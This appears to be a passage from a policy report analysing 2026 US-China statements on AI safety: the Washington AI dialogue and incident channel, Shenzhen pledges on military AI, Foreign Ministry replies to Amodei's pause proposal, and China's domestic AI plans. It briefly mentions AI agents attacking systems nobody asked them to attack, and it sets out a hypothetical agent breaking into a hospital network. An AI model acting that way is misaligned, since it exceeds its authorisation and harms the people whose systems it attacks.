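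Xi did not mention AI in his toast at the state dinner that evening. Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at state dinner held by Trump at the White House* (2026) gives the full text, which covers George Washington's Chinese porcelain, wartime airmen, ping-pong diplomacy and an American who paid for trees in the Chinese desert. People rarely raise AI risk in a toast, so the omission means little. Xi therefore devoted only one sentence of his public remarks during the three-day state visit to the case for human control of AI.

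### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published its list of results late on 25 September as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of eight items. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two passages on AI together. They are so similar that officials must have negotiated them line by line.

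| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

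Both governments promised a "next" exchange, which implies that they had already held one. They may have meant the AI part of the New York talks. Both versions give the same very broad purpose, which is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Officials can keep the promise by meeting to do that, whatever they conclude.

The most visible difference is the name for AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. But China's list uses "AI" throughout, so reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about the American wording on 26 September.

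The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that China "attaches importance to the position of the U.S. side" and respects its choice of term. The spokesperson added that AI was still developing and that the parties could talk more and "seek consensus". The Chinese version, posted on the website of Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal, says that China respects the American *tifa* (提法), an official word for a set formulation. Chinese officials choose their own formulations carefully and would hardly describe one they had adopted as somebody else's. If the parties still had to seek consensus, Xi had presumably not agreed, so the ministry was implicitly contradicting the White House.

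The quarrel over the name matters because the name affects how people understand the agreement. Outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, and the Chinese equivalent (超级智能) means the same. Someone who reads that China and the United States have opened a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" may conclude that they are negotiating over machines that could overpower humanity. The agreed topic is AI in general, including its benefits, so the Chinese name is more accurate. Officials could discuss superhuman AI under either name, but the published terms don't require them to.

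The Foreign Ministry continued to support the talks afterwards. On 28 September it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), published the next day, repeats this support in its headline.

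### What the incident channel would carry

Berkowitz wrote that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for it or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent described it slightly more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says the two sides had agreed on a direct channel "for alerting each other to serious incidents". He said the wider dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

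This could help if, for example, an AI agent belonging to a Chinese company broke into an American hospital network without orders from anyone. American officials might take it for an attack by the Chinese state and retaliate. Beijing could prevent that by quickly telling them that the agent had malfunctioned and sharing technical details to help the hospital shut it out. But the published terms do not make clear whether China would have to do so. Neither government has defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or said whether the duty covers private companies.

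The September texts also leave out who would staff the channel. Bessent and He Lifeng handled AI alongside tariffs, so their offices may oversee it, but someone who understands AI systems would have to be on duty at all hours. The military probably won't staff it, because China's list includes a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces as a separate item from the AI channel.

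Bessent had more definite plans for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways to keep human judgment in command. Sharing test methods would be useful and would not oblige anyone to delay a model that failed. The two governments would also have to decide how much to reveal, because each side could learn something about how to carry out a cyberattack from the other's good tests of whether a model can help with one.

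It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which could mean a formal session or a few words between the presidents. China's readout of that meeting does not mention the dialogue or the channel. Nor does Bessent mention either in the Reuters report on his return, which AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both governments had named November in writing, but if officials did hold a separate session, neither government publicized it much.

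### Three texts in two days

Xi and Trump met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the yearly summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

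Xi discussed AI with three audiences within two days, and he told them different things. He spoke first to business leaders, on 18 November. Xinhua's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026) covers AI in its section on innovation. Xi notes with satisfaction that APEC members have produced large AI models "in large numbers", and he wants them to deepen cooperation on AI so that innovation drives growth. He then invites foreign companies to use China as a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for technologies such as robots, self-driving vehicles and drone delivery.

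The next day he addressed the leaders of the APEC economies. According to People's Daily's *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth". He asked the leaders to build an open ecosystem for innovation and to "encourage the broad application of AI". In this passage, the word "secure" describes the flow of data across borders, not AI.

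Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese readout, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That sentence doesn't mention growth. It comes after drugs, illegal migrants and online fraud, and before Taiwan, so AI is now listed among shared problems instead of opportunities.

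The difference is partly due to the occasion. APEC exists to promote trade, and a host who wants investment will not dwell on catastrophe. Li Qiang had adapted his message in the same way in 2025, when he warned about AI in Shanghai but only promoted it in Tianjin and New York. But any broader set of rules would need help from the governments at the APEC leaders' meeting, several of which have their own AI industries. Xi asked them to spread AI more widely, and he seems to regard its most serious risks as something for China and the United States to discuss with each other.

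Discussing AI bilaterally with the United States fits poorly with what Chinese diplomats tell the United Nations, where they insist that a few countries must not settle AI governance among themselves. But it is the more practical route to early limits, and Xi did at least raise the subject with the right person, Trump, in Shenzhen.

At the meeting of APEC leaders, Trump rejected global rules that he thought would constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the Chinese readout of the smaller meeting, Xi asks for communication and coordination between the two countries and does not propose global regulation. Trump therefore rejected something broader than Xi had requested from him, though the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two positions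 as a direct disagreement.

### "Minimum guardrails" and weapons

Trump told the American network NBC after the meeting that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo is an aggregator, and its article converts sums into yen, so Trump's words may have been translated into Japanese and back. A Reuters report, which The Korea Times ran as *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), also has Trump saying that the two leaders agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but without the word "minimum".

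Trump used the phrase "minimum guardrails" to describe a conversation, not an agreement, and the Chinese readout contains nothing like it. A guardrail could be anything from a label on AI-generated video to a ban on training certain models, so two leaders can approve of guardrails without conceding anything if they have not discussed which kind they mean.

Bessent was more specific on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne quotes him. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These rules differ, since a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but might comply with the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who switched the system on that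 morning. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

China's readout does not mention military AI. Bessent could still be right, because readouts leave things out and Xi's general line about human control would cover weapons too. Bessent may have taken that general line and applied it to the armed forces. Until a Chinese official confirms the military pledge, Bessent's account is evidence of what the Trump administration believes or wants people to believe, and only weak evidence of what Xi accepted.

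Bessent also said that the pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies still had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. By his account, the pledge would restrict how armies use AI but leave both countries free to build it as fast as they can.

### The precedent from Lima

Xi had been more specific with President Joe Biden. When they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, also at an APEC summit, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts, and China's ambassador cited it at the UN Security Council the following month.

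The Lima statement covers one decision about one class of weapon, and a system that could order a nuclear launch without a person's approval would clearly break it. The promise was easy to make and no inspectors check it, but it shows that Xi can endorse a definite rule about AI jointly with the United States. His remarks in Washington and Shenzhen are much less definite.

Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, met in Shenzhen and signed a declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists their other agreements, mainly on UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts. The list does not include keeping AI away from the nuclear launch decision, although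 China and the United States had already accepted that principle in Lima and needed only Russia's signature to extend it.

| What the leaders are said to have agreed | Who has confirmed it | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024: humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | How anyone would check |
| Washington, 2026: a dialogue on AI | Both governments | Who takes part and how often |
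| Washington, 2026: a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | What counts as an incident and who staffs it |
| Shenzhen, 2026: guardrails for AI are good | Trump | What the guardrails are |
| Shenzhen, 2026: humans stay involved in military decisions by AI | Bessent | "Involved" and "major" |

### Was Trump certain to refuse?

A sceptic could say that Xi risked nothing by talking to Trump about control. Trump had made his opposition to limits on AI clear online before Xi's remark in Washington, and he told reporters during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi could therefore present himself as the responsible leader to the American executives and politicians who had been warning about AI for weeks, confident that nobody would ask China to slow down.

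Xi never proposed a limit that Trump could refuse, so the sceptic, though right about Xi's incentives, overestimates his boldness. In the published texts, Xi does not mention a pause, a cap on model size or inspections, even though American chief executives had called for a slowdown that September and his own Foreign Ministry had replied to them. He asked for communication and coordination, a request modest enough that Trump accepted it.

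CBS News reported that the Washington summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. China might find it hard to use an incident channel honestly. To report a serious incident, Beijing would have to admit to its main rival that a Chinese system had gone wrong, and perhaps reveal what the system could do. If it kept quiet and Washington found out, Beijing would be embarrassed to have broken its promise.

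Those burdens begin only when something happens, however. Setting up a channel takes little effort, and China has refused to talk before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart. Because there is no agreed definition of an AI incident, either government could also say that a particular failure did not qualify. China's response to the first serious accident will be much better evidence of its intentions than the announcement was.

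Xi could also have offered more. Trump was sure to reject global regulation, but his treasury secretary was publicly hoping to compare methods for testing models before release. If Xi had replied that China would test its own strongest models for loss of control and share the results if the United States did the same, the administration would have found it awkward to refuse. Such an offer would have had a real chance of being accepted, so it would have been risky for China to make it without meaning it. Xi may have said something like this in private, but neither government has reported it.

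The Washington agreement belongs on step 2 of the scale because it is very close to the invented example for that step, in which the two countries agree to meet and tell each other about serious accidents. Ding, Li and the diplomats had reached the same step mostly with general offers to talk. The Washington agreement is firmer than anything they produced because it is a written agreement with the United States and specifies a month. The military pledge would belong on step 4 if China confirmed it and the two sides agreed on what it meant. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

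## The Foreign Ministry's answers to calls for a slowdown

Xi never said in public whether China would slow down AI development, but reporters twice raised the subject with the Foreign Ministry in late 2026. On 14 September, spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded by complaining about confrontation and people who spread talk of threats. On 8 December, his colleague Mao Ning gave a much milder answer. She supported talks on AI safety at the United Nations and neither accepted nor refused a pause.

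Both questions were about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, and democracies to agree on limits and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," he wrote. He also said a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

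Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO as saying that a global slowdown "will require cooperation with China" and that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He also called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. To Beijing, his call for cooperation looked like a request to join an arrangement designed to keep China behind.

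On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still wanted both coordination with China and export controls. On 6 December, he wrote on X of a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China" that "yes, we should do it" (quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). The two positions are compatible because a pause that China kept to would meet his objection about authoritarian states.

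He rated the chances of such a pause as "very low". According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report, he thought it more realistic that democracies would constrain China with security and export measures, and that China would limit its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party.

### Guo's answer on 14 September

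In the Chinese text of the question published by Xinhua, the reporter said that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called on AI companies to slow their work on frontier technology, and that Amodei had said a continuing Chinese lead in AI would put US national security at risk. The reporter asked for the ministry's comment but did not ask whether China would slow down too.

In a two-sentence answer, Guo said that the development of AI concerned the well-being of all humanity, and that all parties should work together to make it open, inclusive, beneficial to everyone and a force for good. He added that spreading all kinds of threat narratives, and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition, would only disrupt the global governance of AI and was in nobody's interest.

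Guo did not say whether AI was advancing too fast or whether companies in either country should slow down, and he did not mention the incident that had alarmed Amodei. His answer falls below step 1 of the five-step scale because the only dangers he named were rivalry and what other people were saying. At Davos, Ding Xuexiang had also warned about competition, but his warning sounded like a possible reason for restraint. Guo made his similar complaint when asked about people who wanted AI to go more slowly.

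### "Fear-mongering" or "threat narratives"

Most foreign readers saw a different version of Guo's second sentence. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) puts it first and begins it with "fear-mongering", where the Chinese has 散播各种威胁叙事, literally "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". "Fear-mongering" could describe warnings that AI might escape human control. The Chinese phrase could also refer to the narrative that China is the threat, which Chinese commentators on AI were complaining about loudly at the time.

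That July, for example, Hu Dingkun (2026) responded in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily to an American congressman who had cast China as the supervillain of global AI. In *谁才是全球AI领域的"超级反派"？* ("Who Is the Real 'Supervillain' of Global AI?"), Hu insisted that Chinese AI had never been a threat to any country and urged China and the United States to manage AI's risks together. For *美前国防官员撰文炒作"中国AI威胁"* ("Former US Defence Official Hypes 'China AI Threat'"), Suo (2026) interviewed Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University. Wang thought talk of a Chinese AI threat showed American anxiety about losing a monopoly, though he also said China should face up to the security risks of its open-source models.

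The complaint had become more pressing in the week before Guo spoke. Hu Xijin (2026) listed the provocations in *美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域"拼命"的那股邪劲* ("The Americans Are Truly Rattled"). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said there would be no tomorrow if China won at AI. Three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs. A deputy director of the CIA had called Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for spying. According to Hu, a Washington think tank had also discussed military strikes on Chinese data centres.

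Xinhua's first two reports of Guo's answer left out this context. In a short Chinese version that afternoon, Xinhua wrote that he was responding to reports that Altman and Musk wanted to slow AI down, without mentioning Amodei or the claim about China. The English version half an hour later mentioned Amodei but not the claim. Xinhua published the full question only that evening. Readers of the earlier reports could reasonably conclude that the ministry had dismissed a safety proposal as scaremongering. Associated Press also used the word "fearmongering", but explained that the ministry was reacting to a call to curb China's AI.

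"Fear-mongering" is a loose translation but not completely wrong. Guo referred to "all kinds of" threat narratives, and Xinhua's headline that evening called them "AI threat narratives" (人工智能威胁叙事), which could include claims that AI itself is the threat. Guo probably meant mainly the claim about China, since the reporter had just mentioned it and he went straight on to talk about confrontation and competition. His answer is therefore poor evidence of whether China takes warnings about AI seriously.

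### "A cage" for Chinese AI

State media had attacked Amodei's essay before the ministry spoke. On 13 September, the Party newspaper Beijing Daily reposted a quick commentary from Global Times, a nationalist newspaper in the Party's People's Daily group. In Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Taking Aim at Chinese AI! America's 'Tech Right' Brings Out a Cold War Script"), the commentator says the essay looks like a call for "anti-involution" in the AI industry. "Involution" is the Chinese term for competition so intense that nobody gains from it, and Beijing has campaigned against it in its own industries. The commentator saw that Amodei was asking for something Chinese officials might recognise, but treated the request as a disguise for hostility.

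Hu Xijin, a commentator and former editor of Global Times, changed his mind about Amodei's motives within a day. On 13 September, he denied that Amodei had suddenly discovered a sense of responsibility to humanity. He compared American AI to an enormous brain on a weak body, because the United States lacked the electricity, factories and practical uses to match its models. He thought the brain was starting to cause trouble.

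The next day, in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei Wants to Turn the Frontier Slowdown into a Cage for Chinese AI"), Hu (2026) accepted that Amodei wanted to reduce the risk. He said he respected people in technology circles who agreed with Amodei's reasoning, and he described the danger of losing control of AI as imminent. But he objected that Amodei also wanted to use a slowdown to hold China back, by banning chip sales, cracking down on companies that copy American models and guarding those models against theft. Hu argued that AI is still embedded in geopolitics, so people must ask how Washington would use a slowdown.

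This is the most serious Chinese criticism of the proposal, and parts of it are fair. Amodei did say a slowdown could preserve the American lead. But guarding models against theft would also make AI safer, since criminals could misuse a stolen model. Hu also treats loss of control as a problem of American laboratories. He says Chinese companies' models are only three to six months behind, but does not explain why those companies would escape the same problem. If he is right about the danger, China would soon have its own reason to slow down, whatever Amodei intended.

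Hu was giving his own view, and his article could not have influenced Guo's answer because it appeared afterward. But it shows that a prominent nationalist could take the risk seriously and still reject the proposal because of who made it and its terms.

### Mao's answer on 8 December

Bloomberg's reporter asked Mao a more direct question, which Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026) gives in full, citing the Shanghai news site The Paper. The reporter said that Amodei opposed a pause by the American industry alone, but thought all parties should act if they could set up a truly global, verifiable pause that included China. The reporter then asked whether China agreed to take such coordinated measures to slow AI development.

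Mao's answer had four parts:

1. She said that China had noted the remarks. She neither praised nor criticised Amodei.
2. She said that AI must develop in a direction that is good and benefits humanity, that people must judge the degree of regulation precisely, and that they must promptly improve measures to prevent loss of control.
3. She said that developing and governing AI required "genuine multilateralism".
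4. She said that China supported in-depth exchanges on AI safety at the UN and other multilateral forums, practical cooperation, and a global framework with broad consensus, so that all could keep AI safe.

The published versions differ slightly. In Zhang Han's (2026) report for Global Times, *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* ("Does China Agree to Slow AI Development Together?"), Mao ends with "safe, reliable and controllable". Yicai has only "safe", while The News International's English matches the longer ending. In the Global Times version, the reporter asks about a "coordinated slowdown agreement". Zhang does not mention verification, so readers of Global Times did not learn that Amodei wanted a way to check that China had stopped.

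Yicai's headline changes the question in another way. It translates as "Does China support countries working together to discuss mechanisms for pausing AI development?" Mao's answer fits that question fairly well, since she supported talks. But Bloomberg had asked whether China agreed to slow down, and she did not say. She also did not mention verification, which models a pause should cover, or what the United States would have to do first.

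Mao supported discussions that might eventually produce a framework, which is a much smaller step than calling for regulation. She did not say that a pause should be on the agenda. English readers could easily think she went further, because The News International wrote that Beijing had "called for global regulation over the AI industry". Its report omits the UN and the offer of exchanges on safety.

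### Xi's sentence without the speed

Mao took most of the second part of her answer from Xi's keynote at the World AI Conference in July. The table compares paraphrases of the Chinese texts.

| Subject | Xi, July 2026 | Mao, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The faster AI develops, the more the following matters | Not mentioned |
| Direction | People must fix AI's direction firmly | AI must keep to a direction that is good and benefits humanity |
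| Regulation | They must judge its degree (尺度) exactly | They must judge its degree (尺度) precisely |
| Loss of control | They must promptly improve measures against it (防范失控) | The same |

Mao's "broad consensus" also echoes the "consensus-based" global framework that Xi had asked for. Repeating the leader's words is safe for a spokesperson. The ministry had more than a day to prepare, since Amodei posted on Sunday evening in the United States, which was Monday morning in Beijing, and Mao spoke on Tuesday.

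The repetition shows that the warning about loss of control had become a standard line within five months, as some analysts had expected after the keynote. Guo had not used it in September, although it was already available to him. But Xi had also said that faster development calls for better safeguards. Mao left out that part of his sentence, the only part about speed, although she was answering a question about speed.

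An official who thought a pause would be excessive could also speak of judging the degree of regulation "precisely", so the phrase is not evidence of support for a slowdown either.

### Did the position soften?

The simplest explanation for the change in tone is that the two reporters asked different things. In September, the question included a claim that Chinese success in AI endangered the United States, and Guo responded to that. In December, Bloomberg asked about a pause that China would join as an equal, so Mao had no accusation to rebut.

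Amodei had hardly become friendlier to China. He still wanted export controls, and the post that prompted Bloomberg's question described measures to constrain China as part of the more likely outcome. Bloomberg's reporter did not mention this, and neither did *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* ("Unless the Whole World Pauses AI Research, We Won't Stop Either"), Yang's (2026) report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. Yang wrote that Amodei hoped many parties would work together on a slowdown, and listed steps Anthropic had taken alone, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next frontier model and a trial 14-day wait before new models help build their successors. The online outlet Zhi News (2026) carried Mao's exchange with Bloomberg under the hashtag "Should AI hit the brakes?" Chinese readers could therefore find a more sympathetic portrayal of Amodei in December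 than in September.

Another possibility is that China's position softened after Xi's meetings with Trump in Washington and Shenzhen. In Shenzhen, Xi had asked Trump for more coordination on AI's risks, so it would have been awkward for Mao to scorn a proposal for coordination less than three weeks later. The ministry presumably also knew about the hostile parts of Amodei's post, and Mao chose not to attack them.

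Several facts favour the simpler explanation:

- Everything of substance in Mao's answer dates from July or earlier, before either summit. A real change of position would probably have produced something new.
- Mao can be sharp when the subject is an accusation. On 9 September she told the United States to stop making groundless charges about how Chinese companies had built their models, according to Hu, so the difference is not just that Guo has a harsher style.
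- Both answers came shortly before a meeting between Xi and Trump. Guo spoke ten days before the one in Washington, and Mao about a week before the one planned for Miami. If an approaching summit were enough to make the ministry polite, Guo should have been polite too.

The ministry also kept up its complaints between the summits. EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026), dated 16 November, reports that Mao called for international cooperation on AI governance, and its headline leads with her objection to political divisions.

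These two answers can't show whether the ministry softened or was responding to different wording, because the question, the date and the spokesperson all changed. To find out, a reporter would have to ask the ministry another hostile question like September's now that the summits are over. A calm reply would suggest that the ministry's position, or at least its tone, had softened. If the ministry complained about threat narratives again, the wording of the question would be the better explanation. The December answer does show that the ministry can discuss a pause without hostility, which was in doubt after September.

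### Neither yes nor no

Mao's answer belongs on step 2 of the scale because saying that "China supports" exchanges on AI safety is an offer to talk. China had made similar offers since 2023, but this time she repeated the offer when asked about a pause, which would be step 5. She did not refuse a pause, which left open the possibility that China would discuss one.

A refusal would have done China some harm by confirming Amodei's low expectations and giving Americans who oppose a slowdown their best argument, that China would carry on alone. It would also have seemed inconsistent, because the Chinese government had spent three years telling the UN that humans must control AI.

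Trump had rejected calls for a pause on the grounds that it would give China an edge, according to The News International. Beijing might therefore seem to have had little to lose by agreeing to one, since newspapers would have reported that China was ready to pause despite Washington's refusal.

The Foreign Ministry would have needed approval from China's leaders before saying yes to a pause. The leaders may have thought it risky to make a promise that others might hold China to after Trump changed his mind or left office, especially if it included inspections. A government would have reason to avoid the question whether it had decided against a pause or had not yet decided.

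Mao's preference for multilateral forums may soon be tested in practice. Yang reported that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a global mechanism for overseeing AI safety and plans to seek an agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. China is a member, so its delegates would have to respond to a draft text, which is harder to avoid than a reporter's question.

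## What the same leadership says and enacts at home

China's leaders warn about AI at home as well as abroad. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that the technology brought "unprecedented risks", and he devoted about the same share of that speech to danger as he did in his Shanghai keynote 15 months later. But almost every numerical target the leadership has set for AI at home is for growth, and its binding rules mostly cover what companies may offer the public, which leaves them free to train stronger models. This gives some support to the sceptical view that China's leaders warn foreigners about AI while telling their own officials to build it as fast as they can.

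### An oversight system due by 2029

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee, the body of about 200 full members from which the Politburo is drawn, adopted a resolution on reform at a meeting known as the Third Plenum. The official English version, *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (CPC Central Committee, 2024), mentions AI in at least three of its 60 numbered points. Point 8 lists AI among the strategic industries that the government should promote. In point 40, on the internet, the Party calls for better mechanisms for "developing and managing" generative AI. In point 51 it promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in a paragraph that also covers disasters, workplace accidents, and food and drug safety.

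The resolution gives safety about as much weight as growth, and China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) concluded that safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda". The Party is to finish all the reforms in the resolution by 2029, whereas no Chinese leader has given a foreign audience a date for a safety measure. But the Central Committee did not describe the oversight systems, so officials could meet the deadline with strict testing of advanced models or with a new office that reads company reports.

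### Xi to the Politburo, April 2025

Xi went into much more detail on 25 April 2025, at a Politburo study session on AI. It was the Politburo's second session on the subject, after one in 2018, according to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. In the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025, translated by CSET), Xi wants China to "win superiority in the field of AI" and to master advanced chips and basic software. The tools he lists include tax policy, government purchasing, and AI education at every stage of schooling.

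The fifth of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech is about the dangers of AI. Xi says AI brings an unprecedented opportunity but also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He tells officials to speed up work on laws and ethical rules, and to build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. He also tells them to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

That paragraph takes up 74 of the roughly 580 English words on his speech, or 13%, close to the 14% share in the Shanghai keynote. But about three quarters of the Politburo summary is about strengthening China's own AI, whereas growth took up only 16% of the keynote. The comparison is imperfect because the keynote is a full text, while Xinhua's editors shortened the Politburo speech and may have changed its proportions.

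Xi's language about risk was stronger at home in one respect. In the Chinese text of the keynote, he applies "unprecedented" (前所未有) to the pace of innovation and introduces the dangers as "governance challenges". But the Politburo summary does not mention loss of control, and its call for "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software is about independence from foreign suppliers, not safety.

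### Targets for adoption

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, turned the push for wider AI use into instructions for every ministry and province. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets for the use of AI devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The document covers science, factories, farms, shops, schools, hospitals and government offices.

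Safety is the last of the 14 main numbered items in the State Council's text. Officials are to guard against false output, biased algorithms and models whose workings nobody can inspect, and to build the same monitoring, warning and emergency systems that Xi had asked for in April. This item and a few sentences elsewhere on regulation and risk make up about a twentieth of the English text. The estimate excludes a passage on using AI for policing and national security, because that passage is about AI as a tool rather than a danger. The State Council set no numerical targets or deadlines for any of the safety work.

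The adoption targets do not by themselves conflict with restraint, because China could reach 90% with the models it already had, even if it agreed to stop training more powerful ones. But they do raise the number of people a faulty agent could harm. The State Council also wanted stronger models, since it called for breakthroughs in the very large computing clusters that companies need for training. It asked for better ways to assess models' capabilities too, but the stated purpose was to improve the models.

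### The Five-Year Plan

On 12 March 2026, the legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides budgets and regulation across the government from 2026 to 2030. Like the Party's October 2025 recommendations for it, the plan calls for both full implementation of AI Plus and better laws and ethical rules for AI. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), China promises "extraordinary measures" to help it lead in AI and other advanced technologies.

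In EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, most of the AI policy is in Part Four. The government wants more computing power, better algorithms and more data, and it encourages developers to explore "pathways towards general AI". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls this encouragement the most novel addition. It cautions that the Chinese term (通用人工智能) need not mean the human-level AI that English speakers call AGI, and that "exploring" implies no timetable. Even so, the government encourages the work without making it conditional on any safeguards.

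The safety duties come in the last chapter of Part Four. Officials are to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, manage AI risks throughout a system's life, and build monitoring, warning and emergency systems. The only harms named there are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. These duties take up roughly 130 of the about 1,900 English words in Part Four, or 7%. That share probably understates how much of the whole plan concerns safety, because Concordia AI found safety and governance content in several sections.

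Counting how often the plan mentions AI is less useful, because a total doesn't separate promotion from caution. The totals also differ, with Concordia AI counting 30 mentions in the plan, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* reports more than 50 in the draft. The two presumably counted different things.

The table compares these estimates with those for the keynote and a cabinet meeting in October 2026. Each share is the proportion of the English text, by word count, that is mainly about AI's risks, safety or regulation.

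| Text | Share on risk and safety | Targets for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 (summary) | 13% | None |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | About 5% | Over 70% adoption by 2027, over 90% by 2030 |
| Five-Year Plan, Part Four, March 2026 | About 7% | Core digital industries to reach 12.5% of GDP by 2030 (set in Part One) |
| Xi's Shanghai keynote, July 2026 | 14% | None |
| State Council meeting, October 2026 (summary) | 16% | None |

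Xi's two speeches give almost equal space to safety. The long planning documents give it less, partly because a plan for spreading a technology has to cover each industry in turn. Space is also a poor measure of a text's force, because a single sentence in a law can restrict a company more than a chapter of advice.

### The yearly work reports

Every March the premier reports to the legislature on the government's work. According to Concordia AI, Li Qiang mentioned AI only briefly in 2024, as a field for innovation and through the AI Plus programme. In 2025 he added large models, AI phones and computers, and robots. China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* summarises that year's aim as combining China's digital abilities, factories and huge market.

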